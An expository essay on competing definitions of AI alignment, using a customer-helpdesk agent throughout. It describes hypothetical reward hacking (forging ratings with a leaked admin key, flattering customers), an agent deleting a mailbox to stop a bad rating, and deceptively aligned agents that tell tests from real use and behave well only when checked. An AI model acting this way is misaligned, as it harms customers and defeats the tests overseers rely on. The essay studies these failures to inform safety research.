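Another way to exclude strange policies is to compare every policy with a reference policy that people know and trust. The quantiliser, designed by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, does this with a probability distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one (γ here is not the discount factor). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The agent ranks actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of γ's probability, and picks from that fraction at random. It imitates γ when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions to which γ gives nonzero probability.

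The safety argument takes two lines. Sampling from the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

A q-quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference γ, even for kinds of harm nobody has thought of. A 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times as harmful as γ in expectation, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

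Suppose the company's human staff solve the customer's problem 70% of the time, refuse hard cases 25% of the time and flatter 5% of the time, and that once in a billion conversations someone who holds the key misuses it to forge a rating. A 0.1-quantiliser samples from the top tenth of these actions, ranked by rating. Misusing the key ranks first but makes up only a billionth of the staff's actions, and solving the problem fills the rest of the top tenth. The agent therefore forges a rating once in a hundred million conversations and never flatters, which is better than either the staff or a maximiser would do.

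The result depends on the staff, though. If they solve only 5% of problems, refuse 35% and respond to the other 60% with flattery, the top tenth of their responses is half solutions and half flattery, and so is the agent's behaviour. MIRI acknowledges that the outcome depends strongly on how γ is specified, and that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If the agent quantilises each of ten conversations separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions across them can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among the staff, so there would be very little protection against a harmful plan split into ten innocent-looking steps.

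Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. He splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward U and an unknown remainder I. If the remainder is never positive and averages −k over the demonstrators' actions, a quantiliser's true value is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q.

At the helpdesk, the remainder is the true value minus the rating, which is 0 for solving or refusing and −6.8 for flattery. The first group of staff flatter 5% of the time, so k is 0.34. Purely imitating these staff is worth 6.9. A quantiliser with q = 0.7 is guaranteed at least 8.0 − 0.34/0.7, or about 7.5, but at q = 0.1 the guarantee falls to 4.6. The agent would do better than that, but only because the staff's worst habits happen not to have the highest ratings.

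The remainder must never be positive, or must at least have an upper limit, so the proxy may overrate behaviour badly but can't underrate it by much. Without this condition, the proxy can underrate behaviour without limit. Carey shows that if it can still overrate only so far, either plain maximisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

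He also ran three experiments, in a driving task, a walking task and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed reward. The walker, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward. In all three, the agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it and did poorly at the real task, and the quantilisers did better. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 was also clearly better at walking than an agent that simply copied people, but the quantilisers were somewhat worse than such agents at driving and pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The entry *Quantilization* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and these results don't contradict that.

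### Worse than the policy you started with

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a reference policy to define reward hacking, in which a system does well on the reward it was given but badly by the standard its designers had in mind. A definition has to state what makes a reward a reasonable proxy and how bad the outcome must be. Laidlaw et al. noticed that it isn't enough for optimising the proxy to make things worse. Training an agent on the true reward multiplied by −1 also makes things worse, but nobody would say that the agent had hacked a proxy.

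They answer both questions with a base policy, which could be typical human behaviour or the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average reward that policy π earns, with the usual discounting. The proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

E[ (R̃(s, a) − J(base, R̃))/σ̃ × (R(s, a) − J(base, R))/σ ] = r, with r > 0

where E averages over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The rewards may disagree completely about situations that the base policy never gets into.

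Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(base, R)

The proxy is hackable if this holds for some policy that is optimal for it. The definition of a hackable proxy therefore still depends on optimal policies, although hacking itself is something an actual trained policy does or doesn't do.

If each helpdesk conversation is treated as a single step and the first group of staff is the base policy, the average rating is 7.24 and the average true value is 6.90. The correlation is about 0.61, so ratings are a reasonable proxy. An agent trained on ratings is hacking if it ends up flattering (true value 1) or forging (−100), but not if it solves problems (8). If the base policy is instead the second group, who mostly flatter, the correlation is negative, so ratings aren't a proxy and, by this definition, nothing an agent does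 to raise its ratings counts as hacking.

The definition leads to a theorem about how far an agent can safely move from the base policy:

(J(π, R) − J(base, R))/σ ≥ (1/r) [ (J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how much more often π visits particular states and actions than the base policy does. The formula holds for any policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does. The left side is the improvement in true reward, which the company can't observe. The right side is the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy.

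For an agent that always solves problems, χ² is 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2 points over the first group of staff, and the actual improvement is 1.1 points. For an agent that always enters the key, χ² is about a billion. Its ratings rise by about 2 standard deviations, but the penalty is about 25,000, so the theorem guarantees no improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which are correlated when people drive normally. The system trained on speed used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The second environment was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and the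 third was an insulin controller whose proxy prioritised the price of insulin. In the fourth, a language model was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. The fifth was a toy environment in which a robot could make all its tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the true reward for each, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
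|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone ended below the base policy. Adding the penalty prevented this in every case. In traffic and insulin, it also recovered most of the gain that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic simulator it recovered only about a tenth, so staying close to the base policy can mean losing most of the possible improvement. The results with the penalty are medians for the best of several penalty strengths, and a company couldn't choose the strength this way if it couldn't measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues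 also prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists by both rewards but the theorem's bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The tomato results slightly support Demski's view. Training on the penalised proxy achieved a true reward of 9.17, compared with 8.54 from training on the true reward itself. Training on the true reward therefore can't have found the best policy, even in a toy world.

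### Who sets the terms, and for how long?

Hubinger wanted a property of the loss function alone. Each of these definitions needs something more from whoever applies it.

The person also has to choose a scale for ε. If the company asks for ratings out of 100 instead of 10, an agent that always flatters falls 2 points short of the best instead of 0.2, so an ε of 0.5 no longer allows it. The optimal policy is the same on both scales. The sensible choice of ε is the shortfall that remains after training. Russell and Subramanian could prove a bound on that shortfall for simple agents like the mail sorter. Large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning have no such bound, so the company would have to guess.

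Defining optimality relative to a particular machine raises a harder problem, because machines improve. Russell and Subramanian wanted results that would still apply when computers changed, so they also defined a looser standard. In its worst-case version, a program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well in every sufficiently complex environment as any other program does on the original machine. This standard works well for competence, where a constant factor in speed matters little. It doesn't carry over to alignment, because the extra speed may be enough to let an agent unscramble the key.

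Greater capability in fact does two opposite things. It brings training closer to the best attainable policy, which shrinks ε, and it adds new policies to the attainable set. Here is how the verdict on customer ratings could change over the years, with the scrambled key on display and δ at 0.05:

| Stage | What an agent trained on ratings might do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is too small to solve problems | Flatter, which is now the best it can do | Fails |
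| It can solve problems, and training gets within 0.5 of the best | Solve or flatter | Fails |
| Training gets within 0.005 of the best | Solve, and flatter at most 2.5% of customers | Passes |
| The machine can unscramble the key | Forge its ratings | Fails |

A company at the third stage has good reason to use the ratings, even though they would have failed the optimal-policy test. But a verdict based on attainable policies doesn't show the company how close it is to the fourth stage. Someone who expects capabilities to grow slowly may be content to repeat the check for each new system, as engineers recheck bridges when lorries get heavier. If they expect a sudden jump instead, they will want to know about the fourth stage in advance, and can look for it by examining the optimal policy.

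Quantilisers hold up better as agents become more skilled at ranking actions, because the bound of 1/q depends only on γ and q. The drawback is that the agent can't depart very far from what people would do, even for the better, and a company with impatient competitors will be tempted to lower q. It may also be tempted to update γ. If each new agent takes its predecessor as γ and quantilises at 0.1, an action can become ten times as likely with every generation. After nine generations, the agent could misuse the key every time, even if the staff would do so only one time in a billion.

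## Definitions that refer to what the system actually does

If the one agent the helpdesk company deploys solves customers' problems in every conversation, they won't care that another policy could have scored higher by forging ratings. Some researchers therefore define alignment by how the trained system behaves in the situations it encounters. Hubinger's diagram ends in a property of this kind, impact alignment. The disagreement is over whether optimal policies help achieve it.

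### Good behaviour in training, acceptable behaviour elsewhere

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah divides the alignment problem into two parts. The first is to get the behaviour we want on the training distribution, the range of situations that training examples come from. The second is to make sure the system never behaves catastrophically on any other input. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco described this approach in 2021, alongside experiments in which game-playing agents kept their skills in new levels but pursued the wrong goal. They called it generalisation-focused and called Hubinger's approach objective-focused.

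"Outer alignment" has a weaker meaning here. An objective is outer aligned if training on it produces the behaviour people want on the training distribution. Customer ratings might meet this definition. An agent that sent the administrator key would score 10, but this is irrelevant because no agent sends it in training. Flattery is still a concern because agents can flatter during training, but the company can look for it by reading the conversations.

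Shah and others leave the optimal policy out of their definition partly because nobody will ever have infinite data or a model that makes perfect use of it. Developers can also check what their own model did in training much more easily than they can work out how an objective would score every possible situation. Koch and Langosco point out that scores outside the training distribution don't affect the model.

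Moving the ratings to a server the agent can't reach makes them pass Hubinger's test. But if no agent ever sent the key in training, both servers would have given the same rewards in the same conversations. Training with the same random choices would then produce exactly the same agent on either server, even though only the new server's ratings pass the test.

A defender of the test can reply that the difference may matter later if the company keeps training the agent after deployment or trains a successor that explores more.

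Demski, who compared the two approaches in 2021, saw other advantages in Shah's. It doesn't assume that the model contains a search directed at an internal goal, and it can draw on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when good results on a sample carry over to new cases. His comparison, with a correction he made later, comes to this:

| | Objective-focused | Generalisation-focused |
|---|---|---|
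| Outer part | The base objective is aligned with people | The base objective is aligned with people on the training distribution |
| Inner part | The model has a mesa-objective, and it is aligned with the base objective | The behavioural objective generalises acceptably |
| Capabilities | The model does well on its mesa-objective in many situations | The model does well on its behavioural objective in many situations |
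| Grouping | (outer + inner) + capabilities | outer + (inner + capabilities) |

The last row reflects a difference in strategy. An objective-focused researcher wants to give the system the right goal and then make it competent. A generalisation-focused researcher wants to get good behaviour in training and then make sure that whatever produced it carries over to new situations. Demski thought the second strategy offered a weaker guarantee, because a system that succeeds by its standard won't do anything terrible but may not be robustly pursuing what people want.

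He also found a gap in it. To generalise correctly, a system needs information about what people want in situations it hasn't trained on, and the objective can't supply this if only its values during training count. An agent that has only seen red doors can't learn from its rewards whether the door or the colour matters. The information has to come from more varied training data, from the network's built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others, or from some way of shaping its goals directly.

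### What counts as acceptable

Much depends on what counts as "acceptable" behaviour, and Christiano sets two conditions. The first is that we can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder.

Honest mistakes are therefore acceptable, and so is failing to help. A helpdesk agent that meets an unfamiliar printer may recommend the wrong driver or refuse to help, but it must not wipe the customer's disk. The company needs good service only on average but acceptable behaviour every time. Consistently acceptable behaviour is hopefully easy to achieve because the standard is so modest.

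This works well when the agent's job consists of many small decisions and refusing is always an option. One commenter objected that it works much less well when an AI system carries out a single large project, because avoiding catastrophe then depends on all of the system's reasoning and can't be treated as a separate, simpler task.

Shah would settle for acceptable behaviour on reasonably likely inputs, and regards "all inputs" as a goal to work towards. He considers this an advantage over mesa-objectives, which, as people normally use the term, have to apply to every input.

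### How many clean samples are enough?

If alignment is a matter of behaviour, the company can test for it by watching. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked out how much watching is enough for their replacement definition, which requires the trained policy to yield acceptable histories in the simulator with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that a person who sees a simulated history can tell whether it is acceptable. Suppose testers then sample

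m ≥ ln(1/ν)/δ

histories and find nothing wrong with any of them. They can conclude with confidence 1 − ν that the policy's failure rate is no higher than δ.

The proof is short. Let the true failure rate be δ′, and suppose it is greater than δ. The chance that m independent histories are all clean is (1 − δ′)ᵐ. Because 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ for every x, this chance is at most e^(−δ′m), which is smaller than e^(−δm) and therefore smaller than ν. (The paper prints the inequality as eˣ ≤ 1 − x, which is false for every positive x, but the theorem is correct.)

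"Confidence" here means that an agent with a failure rate above δ would pass with probability at most ν. If nearly every agent the company tests is bad, most of those that pass could be bad too, so 95% confidence doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
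| 1 in 16 million | about 48 million |

The last row is the standard of commercial aviation, which took decades to reach. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Even the third row requires 3 million conversations, which would take one person about 25 years of full-time work to judge at a minute each. If a single failure turns up, the company has to fix the agent and start again with a fresh sample.

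Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend a simulator because testing in the real world could be dangerous. They admit that the human judge may miss things. For example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy might do so by gradually making them less intelligent, and the judge wouldn't notice if the simulation didn't track intelligence.

Their definition also counts too many systems as aligned. They class any harm that arises outside the simulator as a side effect or a misuse of technology, not as misalignment. If the helpdesk simulator contains no ratings server, an agent that forges ratings after deployment can still pass. A model that learns from a fixed set of acceptable examples passes however it answers, because the verifier checks only the examples and the model's answers don't change them.

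### A population of requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, no longer rely on a single verdict about a whole history. They represent what people want by a large collection of requirements, each of which has three parts:

(ℓ, D, τ)

Here ℓ is a loss function, D is a distribution of situations and τ is the highest average loss that people will accept. They call each requirement a proxy, since it captures only part of the intention. One helpdesk requirement might be that the agent flatters at most 2% of customers who report fraud. Let 𝒯 be a probability distribution over requirements. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

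P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ]

where P is the probability over requirements drawn from 𝒯, and E averages over situations x drawn from D. This is the chance that h violates a randomly drawn requirement.

The thresholds stop good results in one area from making up for bad results in another. A self-driving system that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting more exactly how people steer on wide, empty roads. If it also has a 50% chance of hitting a certain obstacle, the average hardly changes as long as that obstacle is rare. But if avoiding obstacles is a separate requirement, the system fails it however well it drives elsewhere.

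Aligned-PAC is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. That theory deals with whether a learner's success on the examples it has seen extends to new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask the same about requirements instead of examples, which turns Shah's question about generalisation into a mathematical one.

Their simplest guarantee is for testing a finished model. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, draw n requirements at random from 𝒯 and k fresh examples for each, and accept the model only if its average loss on the sample meets every threshold. Take

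n = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε and k = ln 2/(2γ²), both rounded up.

A model that misses more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than γ passes with probability at most δ. A test with k examples detects a miss that large at least half the time, so testing a randomly drawn requirement detects one with probability at least ε/2. The probability that the model passes all n tests is therefore at most e^(−nε/2), which equals δ.

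For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the company needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. The guarantee holds for a model of any size, trained in any way, and it doesn't involve optimal policies. It requires the company to draw the requirements independently and fix the model before the test. If the company uses the results to improve the agent or choose between agents, it needs a new test.

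It takes more work to measure how much worse the model does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones it trained on. The work needed to get within ε of the true gap grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

They also propose a way to train for the requirements. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model does badly on, trains another, and so on. It then keeps all the models and picks one at random for each conversation. The average over these picks meets every training requirement with high probability, provided that some single model could meet them all by some margin and that every round of training comes close enough to the lowest possible weighted loss.

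The last condition reintroduces near-optimality, which this method needs to build an agent, although testing one doesn't require it. With the same 600 requirements, room to spare of 0.1, training within 0.05 of the best and δ = 0.05, the guarantee also requires about 120,000 rounds of training by their formula, though fewer might do in practice. Because only the average has to meet the requirements, an individual model in the collection could still be very bad.

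Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave two large questions open: how many requirements a system must train on before it will satisfy new ones, and how to construct 𝒯. All their guarantees are relative to 𝒯, so if nobody thinks of a requirement about the ratings server, an agent that would forge its ratings can pass every test. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but warn that it might share the learner's blind spots. Hubinger's test is less exposed to this kind of omission, because anyone who asks what the best possible policy would do has a reason to think about the server.

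### Failures too rare to sample

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, in which no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, in which people have to avoid the worst failures. Sampling suits the low-stakes kind. Suppose the company starts out with no idea of its agent's failure rate and considers every rate equally likely. After m clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n conversations is

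n/(m + n + 1)

After 3 million clean tests, there is about an even chance of a failure in the next 3 million conversations. That is a good record if a failure only annoys a customer, but not if it causes a catastrophe.

The usual reply is to search for failures instead of waiting for them. In adversarial training, people or other models generate examples that make the system fail, and developers train the system on those examples. Christiano, who is hopeful about such methods, has described their main weakness. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth kind of failure, a year of searching finds about 25 kinds, and users who put the system through a thousand times as many situations will find about ten more.

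Testers can't produce some failures. Christiano's example involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could behave well until it sees those primes in its input and badly from then on. Testers can't write that input, but somebody may publish the primes one day, and the model could easily check them by multiplying. Christiano proposes letting the tester merely describe a situation, such as "a message that contains the factors", and then estimate how the model would respond. The definition of alignment would still refer only to behaviour, but to make that estimate the tester would probably have to examine the model's internal workings.

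### New conditions, and tests that the agent recognises

The sampling theorem also holds only if conversations after deployment resemble those in the test. That will stop being true as soon as the company launches a new product or customers learn what the agent responds to. Shah answers that a system needs to behave well only in the situations that arise, and perhaps only for a limited time before developers retrain it on what has changed. In the meantime, developers can train several models and have the system act only when all of them agree, or give one model a veto over another. This seems reasonable for a helpdesk, but it is less reassuring where a single bad action can't be undone, because retraining comes too late and models with similar training may all make the same mistake.

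A more serious problem arises if the agent can tell a test from real use. A deceptively aligned agent whose goal is to forge ratings will then behave perfectly whether it is tested 3 million times or 3 billion, so extra tests give no protection. Researchers found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, although not yet as well as people could.

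One remedy is to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, for instance by drawing them from real conversations. The agent can then only misbehave at random and risk being caught by a test. If there are as many tests as real conversations, its best strategy has a 1/4 chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in real use. With ten times as many tests, that chance falls to about 3.5%. But the company has to keep the tests indistinguishable from real use as its agents get better at spotting them.

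Any behavioural definition correctly classifies an agent that forges ratings after deployment as misaligned, however well it did beforehand, but the company can't find out in time by watching the agent. Hubinger's test of an objective avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on observation, although it also can't reveal whether a particular agent is pretending.

### Mistakes and bad aims

Suppose two AI helpdesk agents each delete a customer's mailbox. One misread a command. The other deleted the mailbox so that the customer couldn't email in a bad rating. The action and the harm are the same, so a definition that considers only what happened must classify both agents the same way. Worse, if the second agent never got a chance to delete a mailbox, the definition would count it as aligned and the agent that misread a command as misaligned.

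Observing the two agents in more situations would help to tell them apart. If the company adds a confirmation step that displays the full command, the first agent will probably notice its error, while the second will confirm the deletion or look for another way to silence the customer. Agents with different aims will usually act differently in some situation, but that situation may never arise, and a definition restricted to situations that do arise would then miss the difference. A definition that covers every possible situation can distinguish the agents, but nobody can check every situation.

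Koch and Langosco accept that behaviour alone does not sharply separate failures of skill from failures of aim, and they place failures on a spectrum between the two. They still think the distinction matters, because a model that becomes inept in new situations can cause accidents, but one that remains competent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Shah also relies on intentions. When Demski asked how he hoped to define "acceptable" without them, Shah replied that he didn't, and that he was happy for it to mean "trying to do what we want". But he rejects the assumption that this trying will take the form of a mesa-objective, such as a simple function that the model maximises. Demski doubted that this made the task much easier, because people would need roughly the same tools for looking inside a model to judge whether its reasoning is acceptable as to find a mesa-objective,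 and they would also have to decide which kinds of reasoning to accept.

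## Definitions that refer to motives and internal structure

One helpdesk agent deleted a mailbox because it misread a command, and another did so to prevent a bad rating. Under the definition of alignment that Paul Christiano published in 2018, the first agent can be aligned and the second can't. He calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if

A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that H would mind it. An aligned AI system could build an unaligned one by mistake. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them more useful but no more aligned, because they were already trying to do what H wants.

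If the assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H really prefers oranges, it still counts as aligned because its aim is to get whatever H wants. That aim also gives it a reason to find out more about H's preferences. An aligned agent would decide whether to ask H by weighing how unsure it is, how much the decision matters and how annoying the question would be.

Christiano admitted that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. The training objective doesn't settle this, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and they mostly pursue other things. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. The definition is also of little use for very weak systems, since it may be meaningless to ask whether a program that can't recognise H is aligned with H.

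### Motive first, competence second

Rohin Shah read Christiano's definition as a proposal to divide the whole problem into building a system with the right motive and then making it competent. The usual division is to define the behaviour we want and then optimise for it.

Under the usual approach, the helpdesk company needs a score for behaviour that is highest for the behaviour it wants. The optimal policy matters from the start, because the score has to be right wherever the optimisation might lead. Under Christiano's approach, the company needs an agent that wants to help. Whether an agent wants to help is a fact about that agent as it is now, and finding it out doesn't require knowing what the best possible helper would do. An agent that wants to help can be more or less skilled, and with middling skill it will help moderately well.

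Shah gave several reasons for preferring to define alignment by motive. People seem able to have the right motive. He could easily imagine a person who sincerely tried to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. He expected an incompetent but well-meaning system to cause small problems much more often than catastrophes. He also hoped that a slightly wrong motive would do less damage than a slightly wrong definition. Finally, defining alignment by motive lets the system consult people as it works, which is awkward to fit into a score fixed in advance.

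Shah also listed drawbacks. Few people had worked on the approach by 2018, and it is informal, whereas the usual approach can draw on the mathematics of expected utility. Many researchers would also say that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as if it were maximising some utility function, so the problems of maximisers would return. Shah didn't find that argument compelling.

Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, accepted the division but doubted that the motive part contains every urgent problem. A well-meaning AI system could still corrupt its users' values, for example by inventing irresistible entertainment or by honestly offering persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Shah thought a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact action until they did. Dai replied that even a system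 that easily realised this would find it hard to do, because what counts as high-impact depends on what one values. A system that is very unsure about people's values might see a risk of irreversible harm in almost anything it does.

This is a serious objection to treating good motives as enough, but a weaker one to the definition. Christiano agreed that a choice of words shouldn't settle which problems matter most.

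### Moving the test inside the model

Hubinger defines "intent alignment" by the agent's behavioural objective, so it has little to do with intent in this sense. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski argued that this definition makes intent alignment a fact about the agent's actual impact, because we find the behavioural objective by looking at what the agent accomplishes. If so, the term seems redundant, since impact alignment already covers that.

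Hubinger has an answer, since his test of the optimal policy excludes honest mistakes. But the answer works only if an observer can tell which actions were mistakes. An observer who assumes the clumsy agent intended everything it did will conclude that it wanted the mailbox gone, and then the agent fails both tests for the same reason.

Demski therefore proposed to define intent alignment by the model's internal mesa-objective instead. An agent is intent aligned, on his proposal, if the optimal policy for its mesa-objective would be good for humans. This gives a simpler diagram than Hubinger's:

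- outer alignment and inner alignment → intent alignment
- intent alignment and inner robustness → impact alignment

Inner robustness means that the agent still pursues its mesa-objective well in situations unlike those in training. This scheme drops objective robustness, which Demski thought was a bit of a shame. But it makes intent alignment the combination of outer and inner alignment, as beginners already tend to assume.

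One commenter added a reason to tie competence to the mesa-objective as well. The maze agent that learned to find red things may be as good as ever at finding them when it goes past the blue doors. It seems to have lost its skill only when measured against the behavioural objective of reaching doors, which was never its own objective.

Demski changed which objective to examine but kept the optimal policy as the test. An agent that searches for the highest rating fails this test because the optimal policy for ratings sends the administrator key, even if the agent will never find the key. The agent also fails Christiano's definition, for the simpler reason that it is trying to get ratings and the company wants problems solved.

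The two definitions can also conflict. An agent might act on its best estimate of what the company wants, knowing the estimate could be wrong, and check with a person when a plan looks odd. The estimate will be wrong somewhere, and the policy that scores highest on it may exploit the error. If the estimate is the agent's mesa-objective, the agent could then fail Demski's test even though it is aligned by Christiano's definition.

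Demski's version also applies only to models that have a mesa-objective. A commenter replied that neither he nor Shah expected such models in practice. He expected models to have competing heuristics, proxies and partial representations of goals, and wanted a notion of intent that would cover these. People don't appear to have a single function that they maximise either, so if intentional behaviour required one, people couldn't act intentionally.

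A helpdesk agent might have habits of tracing faults, soothing angry customers and ending long conversations, and act at each step on whichever habit is strongest. It isn't obvious what the optimal policy for these three habits would be.

Demski answered that the behavioural objective has the same problem, since it also summarises an agent by a function that the agent optimises. The only difference is whether the agent itself thinks in those terms. He has little confidence in utility functions. He prefers to describe a mind as assigning expected values to events and continually adjusting them to fit one another, with no sharp line between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means. This is a reasonable description of an agent, but it doesn't specify anything definite to optimise, which his own definition requires.

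Here is how the three versions of intent alignment apply to three agents.

| Agent | Hubinger | Demski | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to help, but misreads a command and deletes a mailbox | Aligned if the deletion counts as a mistake | Aligned if the optimal policy for its internal criterion is harmless | Aligned |
| Searches for the highest rating, has no key and always solves the problem | Depends which objective the observer infers | Misaligned | Misaligned |
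| Has competing habits that usually solve the problem | Depends which objective the observer infers | Doesn't apply | Depends what counts as trying |

Christiano's more flexible wording leaves "trying" imprecise. One way to make it precise is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which Hubinger mentioned on AXRP as a rival to his own account of optimisation. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. This covers an agent with competing habits, but it again defines motives by behaviour. Hubinger's own definition, based on internal search, avoids that but excludes the agent with habits.

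### Training stories

In 2021 Hubinger himself proposed a framework, "training stories", that doesn't require a mesa-objective or an optimal policy. A training story has two parts, which Alex Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. The training goal describes the algorithm that developers hope the model will run. The training rationale explains why training will produce that model and not some other.

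For the helpdesk, the training goal might be a model that works out what is wrong with the customer's machine, predicts how each reply would affect the fault and picks the reply that fixes it, with no part that predicts the customer's rating. The training rationale would have to explain why training on ratings leads to this algorithm when a model that predicts ratings would score at least as well. "It will solve customers' problems" isn't an acceptable training goal, because a flatterer could do that until the questions got harder, and a forger could do it until it got the key.

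Hubinger's older terms now describe two problems that developers need to solve only if they want a model that optimizes for its loss. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss for which "a model that optimizes for that loss" would be a desirable training goal, and inner alignment is the problem of finding a rationale that leads to such a model.

*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022), which Hubinger did not vet, works through several cases. It splits the rationale into constraints, which any resulting model must satisfy, and nudges, which make the desired model more likely than others that meet the constraints. It then checks whether the goal is safe and competitive, and does the same for the rationale.

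In imitative amplification with regular inspections, a person with transparency tools checks the model during training and discards it if it looks unsafe. The goal is fairly clear, and it can be no safer than the HCH tree, so the optimum is still useful as a limit on how good the goal can be. The rationale is weak because nobody has transparency tools good enough for the inspections. The proposal to train agents in an environment that rewards cooperation has a problem with the goal itself. People have argued that such agents would behave cooperatively, but nobody has described an internal algorithm that would keep them cooperative outside that environment.

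*Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* finds the same fault in OpenAI's plan to build an AI assistant for alignment research. The plan describes how the assistant should behave but hardly mentions what kind of algorithm it would run.

This standard is demanding because nobody can yet write down the algorithm of even an existing large language model, so a mechanistic goal for a future one will be vague at best. The framework is still useful for showing what a developer has left unexplained. Unlike the test of an objective at its optimum, it also covers architecture, data and the order of training.

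### Reward as a cause of motives

Turner would go further and stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise. He gives his reasons in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and asks when training produces a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

His argument starts with what reward does during training. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends and enjoys it. The brain's learning process strengthens whatever thoughts led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". It strengthens the thought "pizza will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person was having that thought. Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely in future, and those computations needn't be about reward.

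Suppose a robot's trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's recognition of rubbish and its habit of picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it foresees that this would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then end up in bins. Because it cares about putting rubbish in bins, it leaves the button alone.

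One objection Turner considers is that training selects for agents with high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that want fitness above all. He adds that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always comes with reward, as doors and the colour red both did in the maze.

The other objection comes from theorems that certain learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the states that can follow it. If a drug on the far side of the world gave enough reward, an agent using value iteration would eventually go to fetch it. Turner points out that real agents don't meet the conditions of these theorems. A robot that tried every action at least once would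 soon destroy itself, and a sensible agent can avoid the drug because it knows what the drug would do to it.

At the helpdesk, training on ratings strengthens whatever the agent was doing before a good rating. If it was flattering the customer, it becomes a better flatterer. If it was tracing a fault, it gets better at tracing faults and may come to care about that, in which case ratings would have produced a good agent even though the optimal policy for ratings is terrible. On this view, how the agent turns out depends on which computations earn the early rewards, and the policy with the key earns none because it is unreachable.

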